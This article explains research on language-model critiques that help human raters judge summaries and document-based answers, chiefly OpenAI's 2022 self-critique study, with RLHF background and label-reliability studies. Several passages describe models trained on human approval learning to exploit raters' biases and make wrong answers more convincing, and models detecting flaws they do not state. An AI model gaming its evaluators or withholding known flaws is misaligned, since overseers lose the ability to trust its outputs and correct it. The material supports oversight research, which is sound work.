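# AI critiques that help people judge summaries and document-based answers

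## Why summaries and document-based answers are hard to check

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can condense a long report into a paragraph or answer a question about a contract or a novel. Researchers call such tasks document-grounded because the answer must rest on a given text or on sources the system has retrieved. A reader who has the text can in principle check every claim, but checking is slow and people miss things. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether critiques written by a language model can help. Each critique is a short text in ordinary language that names a flaw in a summary or answer, and a person reads the critiques before reaching a verdict. Researchers call this person a rater, labeler, evaluator, or judge. A critique is called a self-critique when it comes from the model that wrote the answer or an equally capable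 copy of it.

An invented example shows what a rater has to do. Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

> Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street swimming pool in September. Four of the nine councillors opposed the closure. An engineer told the meeting that repairs would cost £2.1 million; the council has set aside £600,000. Swimming lessons will move to Harwick High School until March, when the school starts its own building work.

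A reader asks what will happen to the pool and its lessons, and a model answers:

> Harwick council voted unanimously to close the Mill Street pool in September. Repairs would have cost £2.1 million, and visitor numbers had been falling for years. Swimming lessons will move to Harwick High School.

The word "unanimously" contradicts the article. The claim about visitor numbers is unsupported. It may be true, but the article has no information about it. Both are failures of faithfulness, which requires the source to support everything in a summary or answer. The remaining flaw is that the summary omits that the lessons have a venue only until March, so a parent who relies on it will not know this. This is a failure of coverage, the extent to which a summary includes what matters in the source for the question asked.

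These flaws take different amounts of work to find. A rater can catch the contradiction by checking the word "unanimously" against the vote in the article. The rater can also look up the claim about visitors, but has to search the whole article to establish that nothing supports it. Nothing in the summary points to the omission. The sentence about lessons is true and reads well, so a rater will notice the gap only by reading the source, deciding what matters in it and comparing that with the summary. This takes seconds for a four-sentence article, but in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), raters needed more than 12 hours on average just to read a whole book.

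Better models have not removed the problem. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people score human-written summaries and those of five models without knowing which was which. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded) scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall mark can hide this difference, because fluent prose makes up for thin content. Their raters, who scored each quality separately, still ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model.

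### How ratings become a training signal

Developers use human verdicts to grade finished systems. They also train systems on these verdicts, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied this method to posts on the discussion site Reddit in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

They started from a language model that had learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. They trained it further on demonstrations, which are examples of people doing the task; here these were the summaries that posters had written of their own posts. The model then produced new summaries, and raters looked at pairs of summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the choices. For a post x and a summary y it outputs a number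 r(x, y), and training adjusts these numbers until the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

fits the raters' choices as well as possible. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference in score into a probability. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the summarising model, by trial and error, towards summaries with a high total reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

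Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to summary y, π₀(y|x) is the probability it assigned before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from π₀. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of summaries, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, raters at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually higher predicted reward went with lower human preference.

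The method worked well with the penalty in place. Raters preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to the ones the posters wrote 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only from demonstrations, the figure was 43%.

The last two steps get all their information about quality from the raters' choices. If the raters of the Harwick summary skim the article, they may prefer the smooth version to a clumsier one that includes the March deadline. The reward model will then score smoothness above including the deadline, and reinforcement learning will produce more summaries that read smoothly but omit deadlines. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model may learn in this way to give answers that look good while exploiting the evaluator's biases. Later experiments found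 that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

An early OpenAI experiment shows how a rater's shortcut can shape a model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of several summaries under instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy. The resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and raters preferred its output to the human-written reference summaries in 96% and 84% of cases. The researchers suggested that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and that it is quick to check, so raters who looked mainly for it could work fast. When the researchers checked the copied summaries, nearly all were faithful to the source (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news), but the raters had rewarded copying when the researchers wanted a model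 that summarised.

### Earlier ways to make checking cheaper

Asking raters to compare summaries was a way to save effort, since choosing is faster than writing. Wu and colleagues found that, for short passages of fiction, raters took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. Raters still have to read the passage to notice what a summary omits, and this takes as long as before unless they judge several pairs on the same passage. The better summary is also not always obvious. On a sample of comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Their training set still took thousands of hours of raters' work, and they suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate as one direction for future work.

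Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the time raters spend reading. They presented this as an approach to scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight), the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided. Their system cut a book into about 200 passages and summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained. Raters at each level judged a summary only against the text the model had received at that level, so nobody had to read the book to give feedback. Judging one summary this way took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read a book and summarise it.

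For the final test, raters read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and scored the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but its average was well below that of human writers. Errors had built up from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which was given only that passage, summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater one level up sees only the summary from the level below, and so cannot catch such a mistake or notice a missing detail. Wu and colleagues accept that letting raters consult the original text might have helped, but they left it out partly because it would have made the raters' task harder.

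DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), answers a question and attaches a supporting passage from a web page or a document that the user provides. A constraint on the model's output guarantees that the passage is quoted word for word. Raters then judge whether the answer is plausible and whether the quotation is enough to show that all of it is true. GopherCite's answers passed both tests for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. Human-chosen answers and evidence passed for 83.5% of the factual questions. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions where its reward model gave its answers the lowest scores, its pass rates rose to about 90% and 80%.

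A quotation makes a supported claim quick to confirm, and for the Harwick summary it would have exposed "unanimously" at once. Menick and colleagues themselves describe limits to this approach. On a test built around common misconceptions, raters marked 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A model can also quote the one study that favours a claim and leave out the failed replications. Some claims can't be supported by a short quotation. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require going through them all. Quotations also don't reveal omissions, since there is no claim to attach a quotation to. To partly address selective quotation, Menick and colleagues suggest a second, adversarial system that looks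 for evidence against the answer, which is close to the idea of a critique.

### How reliable human labels are

In all these methods, a person makes the final judgment. Two studies from 2026 examined such judgments in benchmarks, which are public collections of labeled summaries that researchers use to test automatic checkers.

Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters are more lenient and pass a summary when most of it is right. They had five freely downloadable language models mark every sentence in four benchmarks as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), and combined the marks for each summary in two ways. One was the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is marked unfaithful. The other was the mean, which gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0.67.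 They measured which correlated better with the benchmark's label. Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum must correlate better if raters apply the usual definition and the models' marks are accurate enough. In a hand check of sentences from 100 summaries, all five models met the required accuracy.

The mean did better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. Zhang and colleagues also counted the summaries labeled "faithful" in which each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries labeled "faithful" in the four benchmarks. A hand review of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged confirmed 61 as unfaithful. A separate check of single sentences found an error similar to the Harwick one, in which a sentence reported unanimous support for a resolution but the source had only "the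 ayes have it".

The evidence that raters habitually average is weaker than these totals suggest. The authors did the reviewing themselves, on small samples. In HaluEval, one of the two benchmarks with a uniform result, the "faithful" items are the original reference summaries and the "unfaithful" ones are altered versions, so the labels do not record a rater's judgement of each text. In the other, over half of the sentences in the hand-labelled sample were fragments or too unclear to judge. The correlations also cannot distinguish a rater who forgives a small error from one who misses it, though this difference does not matter for training because the flawed summary passes either way.

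*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined doubtful labels in two summary benchmarks, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 235 summaries from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval, giving a reason for each verdict and quoting the first unsupported words. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases and 55 of 63 SummEval cases. With the revised QAGS-C labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller and were partly extrapolated to the 142 cases that nobody reviewed.

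This procedure is already a kind of critique assistance, and it has a weakness that any such experiment must address. The reviewers, who both co-wrote the study, read the models' reasons before deciding. They may have recognised real errors that the first annotators had missed, or they may have been persuaded by the reasons when the first annotators were right. Without an independent standard, there is no way to tell which happened. Where the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the majority of five labels decided the case, and two of those labels came from the models.

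Raters also report flaws that are not there. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions that a model had generated from longer ones. Only 24% passed the attention checks. In-house experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half, and the problem was worse with longer source texts. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the source marked it as made up.

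### The bet on critiques

The case for critiques is that recognising a valid critique should be easier than finding the flaw yourself. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a bug in a computer program, which is easier to verify than to discover. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already proposed a related change in what people are asked to produce. Two raters may disagree about a summary's score because they weigh its faults differently, yet each may accept that the other has described a real problem.

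In the Harwick case, a critique might read: "The summary leaves out that the school can host the lessons only until March." The rater can check this by searching the article for "March", whereas the summary alone gave no sign of the omission. A critique that nothing in the article supports the fall in visitor numbers helps less. It points the rater to the right phrase, but to confirm it the rater must still search the whole article, which in a long document is most of the work of checking without a critique. A critique can also be false, or true but trivial, so the rater has to judge both its truth and its importance.

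Experiments on critiques measure three different outcomes: whether raters find more flaws, whether they judge more accurately, and whether the model writes better answers. Raters judge more accurately when their verdicts more often match the ground truth, a reference verdict that doesn't depend on the rater being tested. A rater who rejects a sound answer because of five petty objections has judged it less accurately despite finding more flaws. More accurate verdicts may lead to better answers through training, but a model can also improve its answers by using critiques to revise its own work. No person is involved in that case, so the improvement isn't evidence that people judge better.

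Accuracy is the hardest of these to measure on summaries, because the available ground truth often consists of human labels like those that Zhang and colleagues and Atasoy and colleagues found inadequate. Experimenters can get around this by planting flaws themselves. Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, so the experimenters knew in advance which flaws a careful rater should find.

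## OpenAI's 2022 experiment with critiques of summaries

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published a study in which they trained a language model to criticise summaries, then counted how many flaws people reported with and without its critiques. In the best-known result, people who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. That figure counts every reported flaw, including objections that were wrong.

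### One model for six tasks

The raters, who were contractors paid by the hour, worked on topic-based summarisation, in which a summary covers one aspect of a text, such as a character's motives or the history of a church. They read short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news), and wrote one to eight questions about each passage, with answers of up to a paragraph. Their instructions were to avoid topics that a keyword search would settle and to choose topics that an ordinary summary would not fully cover. They usually added one question that the passage did not address, for which the correct answer was a blank. The resulting dataset had over 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages. Most passages were shorter than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or roughly 1,500 English words.

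Saunders and colleagues call answering these questions the base task. They trained one model to do it along with five related tasks:

| Task | What the model receives, besides the passage | What it produces | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | A summary | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? | 31,279 |
| Critique | Question, answer | A critique | 15,277 |
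| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | 41,724 |
| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that deals with the critique | 14,323, shared with direct refinement |
| Direct refinement | Question, answer | A better answer | (see above) |

Most of these tasks need a model's output, so the team gathered the examples in three rounds and retrained the model after each. In the first round, raters wrote questions and answers. In the second, they saw several of the model's answers to each question, rated each answer from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques, starting with the most serious. Each critique had to name one specific problem, and often came with a rewrite of the answer that fixed it. Raters also graded each critique's severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as bad as the one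 before. By the third round, the model could write critiques itself. It wrote 8 to 16 for each answer, and raters marked the helpful ones.

The critiqueability labels were a by-product of the second round. An answer counted as flawless if the rater wrote no critique of it, and raters had to write one whenever they rated an answer below 7. The model therefore learned to predict whether one of these raters, working unaided, would critique an answer. If raters routinely missed some kind of flaw, the training data labeled answers with only that kind of flaw as flawless.

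For the two yes-or-no tasks, Saunders and colleagues did not just take the model's more likely reply. They calculated a score from the probabilities it gave to each:

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.1, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. This is called the critiqueability score when the model is judging an answer and the helpfulness score when it is judging a critique. The model will write a critique of any answer, even a perfect one, because every critique in its training data came after a "Yes". A user can use the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score to rank the critiques afterwards.

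The team used only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the model learned to reproduce what people had written or marked. They point out that a model trained this way is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written.

OpenAI's researchers used one model both to answer and to criticise because a separate, weaker critic might miss errors that the answering model could detect. When both tasks use the same parameters, the critic can in principle draw on any information the model has about a flaw. However, the study found that the model could not describe every flaw it could detect.

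One of the paper's examples uses *The King (Minecraft short story)*. The narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself, and at the end thanks him as "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task is to summarize the story's setting. The model's answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, calls the king good and active, and describes the narrator as a child who has long been puzzled by him. The critique is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The conditional refinement changes the opening to "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft" and keeps the other details.

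The flaw is a lack of coverage, and a rater who has read the critique can confirm it by looking for the game's name. The critique doesn't address the two of the answer's three sentences that are about the king and the narrator, although the question was about the setting. Both sentences remain in the revised answer.

### Six raters for every question

For the main experiment, raters received a question and an answer and had to write as many different critiques as they could think of, with no time limit. Saunders and colleagues told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed, but to spend long enough to cover all possible critiques in at least 90% of cases. The researchers chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, up to about 2,900 words, because they expected critiques to make more difference on longer texts.

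Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a person wrote an honest one and then a misleading one, with a flaw that was meant to be serious but slow to find. For each answer, one rater wrote criticisms unaided and another wrote them with the model's help, so each question had six conditions and six raters. None of the raters had seen the passage before.

The raters with help saw eight critiques from the team's best model, which had also produced the model-written answers. For variety, the researchers sampled the critiques at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They removed duplicates, sorted the rest by helpfulness score and displayed the scores. A rater could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. Every rater also rated the answer from 1 to 7 and labeled each critique with a severity and a category: coverage,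 accuracy, coherence or other.

Several of the eight critiques in a set could describe the same flaw. The paper includes a set from a similar test, about a summary of Noël Oakeshott's family. Four of the eight make the same criticism in slightly different words, that the names of her children are missing. They scored between 0.94 and 0.95, and a rater marked all four as helpful. Another critique, that the summary omits her father's opposition to her marriage, scored 0.83, but the rater marked it as unhelpful.

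### What raters found with help

Raters with help gave about 50% more critiques than unaided raters, and the number rose for all three kinds of answer. Most of their critiques were ones the model had suggested, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unaided raters wrote in total, which implies that they wrote only about half as many of their own. So the suggestions partly replaced the raters' own searching, which could matter when the model misses something.

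Unaided raters found something to criticise in 54% of the model's answers and gave an average mark of 5.6. With help, they criticised 78% and the average fell to 4.9. Minor critiques and critiques about coverage increased the most. Major and critical critiques also became more common, and critiques of inaccuracies increased modestly. Raters took slightly longer with help, but only because they wrote more; each extra critique was associated with about one extra minute.

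The paper includes ten cases chosen at random from those in which all three assisted raters adopted at least one critique. In one, an honest summary describes a man looking for his coworker Mike at "the court". The unaided rater gave the summary 7 out of 7 and wrote no critique. An assisted rater adopted a correct suggestion that the two men work at a golf course, and gave the summary 5.

In another case, the writer of a misleading answer about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs changed a phrase to say that the ministry prevents offences "by the judges and ministry staff". The unaided rater missed this and complained of two omissions, while the assisted rater adopted a critique that identified the planted error.

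Raters did not always need help to find an error. In one story, Israeli soldiers come for a girl's father, but the misleading summary says they came for her mother. Both the rater with help and the rater without it noticed the error. The rater with help called it critical but still gave the answer 7 out of 7, so individual marks can be hard to interpret.

### How many of the critiques were right

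Raters might have written more critiques because they accepted bad ones. Saunders and colleagues checked this on the misleading answers, each of which had at least one known flaw. The person who planted the flaw had written down the critique that raters should make of it. That person then checked whether the raters had made that critique and judged whether their other critiques were valid.

Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, so if the two are independent, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 7 and is unlikely to be due to chance. Going from 27% to 45% is an increase of two-thirds, although the paper's introduction describes it as finding the flaws "50% more often".

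The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it. The number of valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures also give the number of invalid critiques. If v is the number of valid critiques per answer and p is the share that are valid, the total is v/p, and the number of invalid ones is v/p − v:

- without help: 0.62/0.73 − 0.62 ≈ 0.23
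- with help: 0.96/0.71 − 0.96 ≈ 0.39

For every 100 misleading answers, raters with help found 34 more valid critiques and about 16 more invalid ones, so roughly a third of the additional critiques were wrong. Raters also found a few valid flaws that counted as novel, 0.24 per answer with help and 0.18 without, a difference within the margin of error.

How critiques affect the accuracy of a verdict depends on what the rater does with them. An editor who works through the list will fix more real problems but also make more needless changes. A rater who has to pass or fail the answer may fail a sound one because of a single bad critique. The misleading answers cannot be used to detect that mistake, because every one of them contains a flaw, so a rater who rejected them all without reading would always be right.

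Measuring accuracy would also require answers that are known to be sound. The honest human answers can't serve as these, since they contain real mistakes such as the golf course that became a court. For the model's answers the study has no independent verdicts at all. Out of every 100, help raised the number that raters criticised from 54 to 78. Suppose that help only ever added criticism, and that a share s of the 24 newly criticised answers really were flawed. The number of correct verdicts would then change by

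24s − 24(1 − s) = 24(2s − 1)

If three-quarters of the 24 were flawed, accuracy would rise by 12 percentage points, and if only a quarter were, it would fall by 12. The study does not establish what share were flawed.

Critiques improve the training signal for RLHF only if they lower the marks of worse answers by more than those of better ones. If critiques took 0.7 points off every answer, every comparison would have the same winner as before.

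### Comparisons, quotations and fewer critiques

Saunders and colleagues had first asked raters to choose between answers with the help of critiques, using the combined judgment of five unaided raters as the ground truth. Critiques made raters faster. Critiques written by people also led raters to agree with the group of five significantly more often, but the improvement with the model's critiques was small enough to be noise. A clear result would have needed far more labeling, so the team switched to counting critiques, which they expected to show an effect most easily.

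This failed test came closer to measuring accuracy than the experiment that replaced it, but its ground truth could hide a real benefit of critiques. If most of the five unaided readers who set the ground truth overlook the March deadline in the Harwick article, their combined judgment may favour the summary that omits it. A rater who notices the omission because of a critique would then count as wrong.

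To make critiques easier to check, the team also retrained the model to supply supporting quotations with each critique, and gave raters buttons that scrolled to the right place in the text. Raters did not find more flaws, but they saved a little under a minute. A much simpler program, which highlighted the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the passage, saved almost as much time.

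An earlier test compared four critiques with eight:

| Critiques shown | Minutes taken | Critiques the rater wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

The first four suggestions added 0.32 critiques and the next four another 0.25, so raters still adopted suggestions from further down the list. Seeing four suggestions may also have saved raters some time, but the difference is about the size of its standard error. The results cover only speed and the number of critiques, so they don't show whether the later suggestions were as sound as the earlier ones.

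### Critique quality and model size

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model can make mistakes it is able to recognise, because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. They still had to find out whether this stays true as models improve, because better models make fewer and subtler errors for their critics to find.

The researchers compared five models. Because the models had learned from different text, parameter counts were a poor guide to ability, so the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted the human examples. Each model answered questions and criticised its own answers, and raters judged both the answers and the critiques. The raters found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of the weakest models' answers, compared with over 30% for the best. When the better models' answers did contain a flaw, they were also harder to criticise. Even so, the better models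 more often wrote helpful critiques of their own answers, both across all answers and among only those in which raters had found a flaw themselves.

The best model's critiques were still much less helpful than human critiques, but they were helpful more often than critiques from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Saunders and colleagues were surprised at how well InstructGPT did without any training in criticism.

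The evidence for the trend with size has some weaknesses. The training set had more critiques of answers from the stronger models, which could have given those models an advantage, though the team thought the effect was minimal. They repeated the test on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words, where a program can check every critique, and found a similar but less clear pattern. They saw no strong reason to think that critiques must improve with scale, and did not know whether the trend would hold with reinforcement learning.

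### Objections and replies

The task was not hard. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. Saunders and colleagues consider the gains more notable for this reason, since an easy task leaves little room for help, but they accept that the benefit might not carry over to hard tasks.

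Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, called the 50% figure a "surprisingly strong result" for a model that was not superhuman in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He suggested this might be because the raters were not very careful, or because even models that are not very smart are good at noticing random flaws.

If the raters were careless, adding a second unaided rater might have helped as much as the critiques did. If two unaided raters each had an independent 27% chance of finding a planted flaw, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.73² ≈ 47%, about the same as for one rater with help. The real figure would probably be lower, because some flaws are hard for everyone, and a second rater would double the cost. The experiment did not include this comparison, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test critiques against any other form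 of help. The instruction to read only as much as necessary may also have widened the gap between aided and unaided raters, since the model had the whole passage to work from.

Some of the extra critiques were petty. One question asked about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, and the model's answer listed them. The unaided rater gave the answer 7 out of 7. The rater with help adopted the suggestion that it should say the Treasury is the government's finance department, rated its absence a medium flaw and gave the answer 5. The model had given that critique a helpfulness score of only 0.17. The flaw planted in the misleading version was that it didn't say there were almost 50 responsibilities in all, and neither rater found it.

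Saunders and colleagues admit that some critiques were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky". They can point to the rise in major and critical ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the raters graded the severity of their own critiques. In the Azerbaijan case, the person who planted the error called it minor, while the rater who found it with help called it major.

The critic had also learned from the same pool of raters it later helped. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as using models to make their raters more careful. In effect, the critic shows each rater what many colleagues would tend to notice. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't test the harder case for scalable oversight, in which nobody in the pool would notice the flaw. A critic that imitates people is also likely to miss the kinds of flaws they seldom mention.

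A more basic difficulty is that people have to judge the critiques too. Saunders and colleagues note that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Their raters agreed with one another about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, which was no better than when comparing answers. This weakens the idea that critiques are easier to judge than the answers they criticise, but does not refute it, because two people can accept that both critiques are valid and disagree about which is more helpful. The team's main safeguard against misjudged critiques was to plant flaws in some answers, but only one of the three kinds of answer had them.

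OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published two months after the study, nevertheless cites the 50% increase as an example of models helping people evaluate other models. It also warns that such help could amplify even subtle biases or inconsistencies in the assistant. The summary critic had one visible leaning, since most of its critiques were about missing information. A model can usually satisfy such a complaint by writing more, so training on ratings made with this critic's help could make summaries longer. The team did not train a model on such ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would produce better summaries or merely longer ones.

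Leike suggested measuring accuracy more directly, by deliberately making better or worse versions of an answer and then measuring how quickly and accurately people judge them with different kinds of help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors in a harder task, checking computer code. They trained their larger critic with reinforcement learning, and they describe the summary study as their closest predecessor.

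## Whether a model can state the flaws it detects

A critique can alert a rater only to flaws that the model puts into words. Saunders and colleagues asked whether their summarising model could detect flaws it failed to describe. They examined the gap between each pair of three abilities: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and critiquing an answer so that a person can see what is wrong with it (C).

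The GD gap is the amount by which discrimination exceeds generation. If the gap is positive, the model can tell to some extent when its own answer is poor, and a developer can use the model's scores to discard bad answers. A rater who sees only the critique benefits only if the critique explains the fault.

The GC gap is the amount by which a model's critique ability exceeds its generation ability. A positive gap means the critiques give the rater enough information to pick out answers that are better than the model's average. If the gap is negative, the model can write a good summary but cannot show the rater why a worse one is worse, so training on the rater's verdicts would do little to discourage the worse one.

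The CD gap is the amount by which a model's ability to detect flaws (discrimination) exceeds its ability to state them (critique). Suppose the model gives a poor score to the Harwick summary that omits the March deadline, but its critique is about the wording. The rater sees a petty objection and may approve the summary. Saunders and colleagues found this gap especially interesting because a model that always explained the flaws it detected would let people notice misleading answers directly. They did not expect the gap to be easy to close. People have a similar gap when they can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain why a particular photograph does not show a dog.

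### Measuring the gaps with two answers

Saunders and colleagues put the three abilities on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers each yielded. For G, they took a single answer from the model. For D, they took two answers to the same question and kept the one with the lower critiqueability score. For C, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe they were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less severe critique. An invalid critique counted as the least severe.

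The model might write two summaries of the Harwick article, with only the first mentioning the March deadline. Their critiqueability scores are 0.4 and 0.7, so the discriminator correctly keeps the first. The model criticizes the first summary for not naming the street, which the person accepts as a minor flaw. It wrongly criticizes the second for misstating the cost of repairs. The second summary wins under C, although it is worse, because neither critique mentions the deadline.

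One of the study's yardsticks was how often raters preferred the selected answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. This win rate has a ceiling. Suppose the comparison answer is picked at random from the N samples, no two samples are equally good, and the selector always finds the best. With probability 1/N the comparison answer is the selected answer itself, which counts as half a win. Otherwise the selected answer wins outright:

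win rate = (N − 1)/N + (1/N) × ½ = 1 − 1/(2N)

For N = 2, the ceiling is 75%. It would be two-thirds if the comparison answer were a fresh third sample, because each of the three answers would be equally likely to be the best.

A selector that picks the better of two answers with probability q has a win rate of ¼ + q/2. Random picking therefore gives 50%, the same as G. If the discriminator picks the better answer for 80 of 100 questions and the critiques lead to the better answer for 70, their win rates are 65% and 60%, and the CD gap is 5 percentage points. A small gap can thus reflect a difference in accuracy that is twice as large.

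### Results on summaries and artificial tasks

On summaries, selecting answers with either the discriminator or the critiques gave better answers than the model produced on average. The discriminator did better than the critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques but also discriminated better, so the discriminator's lead was about the same at every model size. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing one, but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

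Raters supplied the ground truth for these comparisons, and the discriminator had learned from the same pool of raters, so it is scored as correct when it misses the same flaws they do. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement would have a serious problem if raters systematically missed flaws.

Their four artificial tasks, with a program as the judge, avoid it:

| Task | What the model must produce | What a critique states | D compared with C |
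|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Worse |
| 3-SAT | True/false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values do not satisfy | Better |
| Alphabetising | A list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Worse |
| RACE | Answers to two multiple-choice questions about a passage | Which answer is wrong, and the right one | Worse |

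In the paper's addition example, the model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The gap between detecting flaws and stating them (the CD gap) may have narrowed with model size on most of these tasks, but it widened on RACE. On RACE, using critiques to select answers worked almost as well as having a perfect judge select them.

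A negative CD gap, where the model seems to explain flaws it cannot detect, probably arises because C includes a check by someone who can recognise a valid critique. Suppose the model has answered D to the second RACE question and assigns a 40% chance to this being wrong. The discriminator has to give a score based on that estimate. The critic, which must always produce a critique, can propose that the answer should be A. If the program confirms this, the answer counts as flawed. If not, the bad guess does little harm.

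A person who checks critiques of summaries gives C the same kind of advantage. Saunders and colleagues regard this as a real benefit of keeping a person in the loop, but it means that C measures more than the model's own ability. They tried replacing the person's judgment of the critiques with the model's own helpfulness score. On summaries, this did about as well as the human check, though the results were noisy. They suspected that the same change would remove the negative gaps on the artificial tasks, but they had not trained the models to judge helpfulness on those tasks and did not test it.

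The advantage makes the result on summaries more telling. Critiques had a person's help, and the discriminator still did better.

### Hidden knowledge or surface cues

Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. But a discriminator can score an answer correctly without any knowledge of its flaw. They point out that the discriminator might recognise a particular rater's writing style and have learned that this rater's answers are often criticised. The answers in the gap test came from a model, but that model had learned by imitating raters, so its answers could also have reflected their habits. A discriminator might also score the Harwick summary with the deadline higher merely because it is longer, in which case the model has no unstated critique to offer.

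Another of their tests rules out one version of this explanation. In pairs of honest and misleading human answers, the critiqueability score identified the honest answer better than the helpfulness score of the model's best critique did. Sampling more critiques narrowed the gap, but the improvement seemed to level off before closing it. The writer's identity cannot explain this gap, because it is the same within each pair. However, people may write differently when they are trying to mislead, and the discriminator could have detected that. The comparison may also have understated how well critiques do, since the helpfulness score may rate petty objections above severe ones.

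The 3-SAT result is harder to attribute to style, because the answers are only lists of true and false values. Still, the discriminator might have made a rough estimate that the values were wrong without locating an unsatisfied clause.

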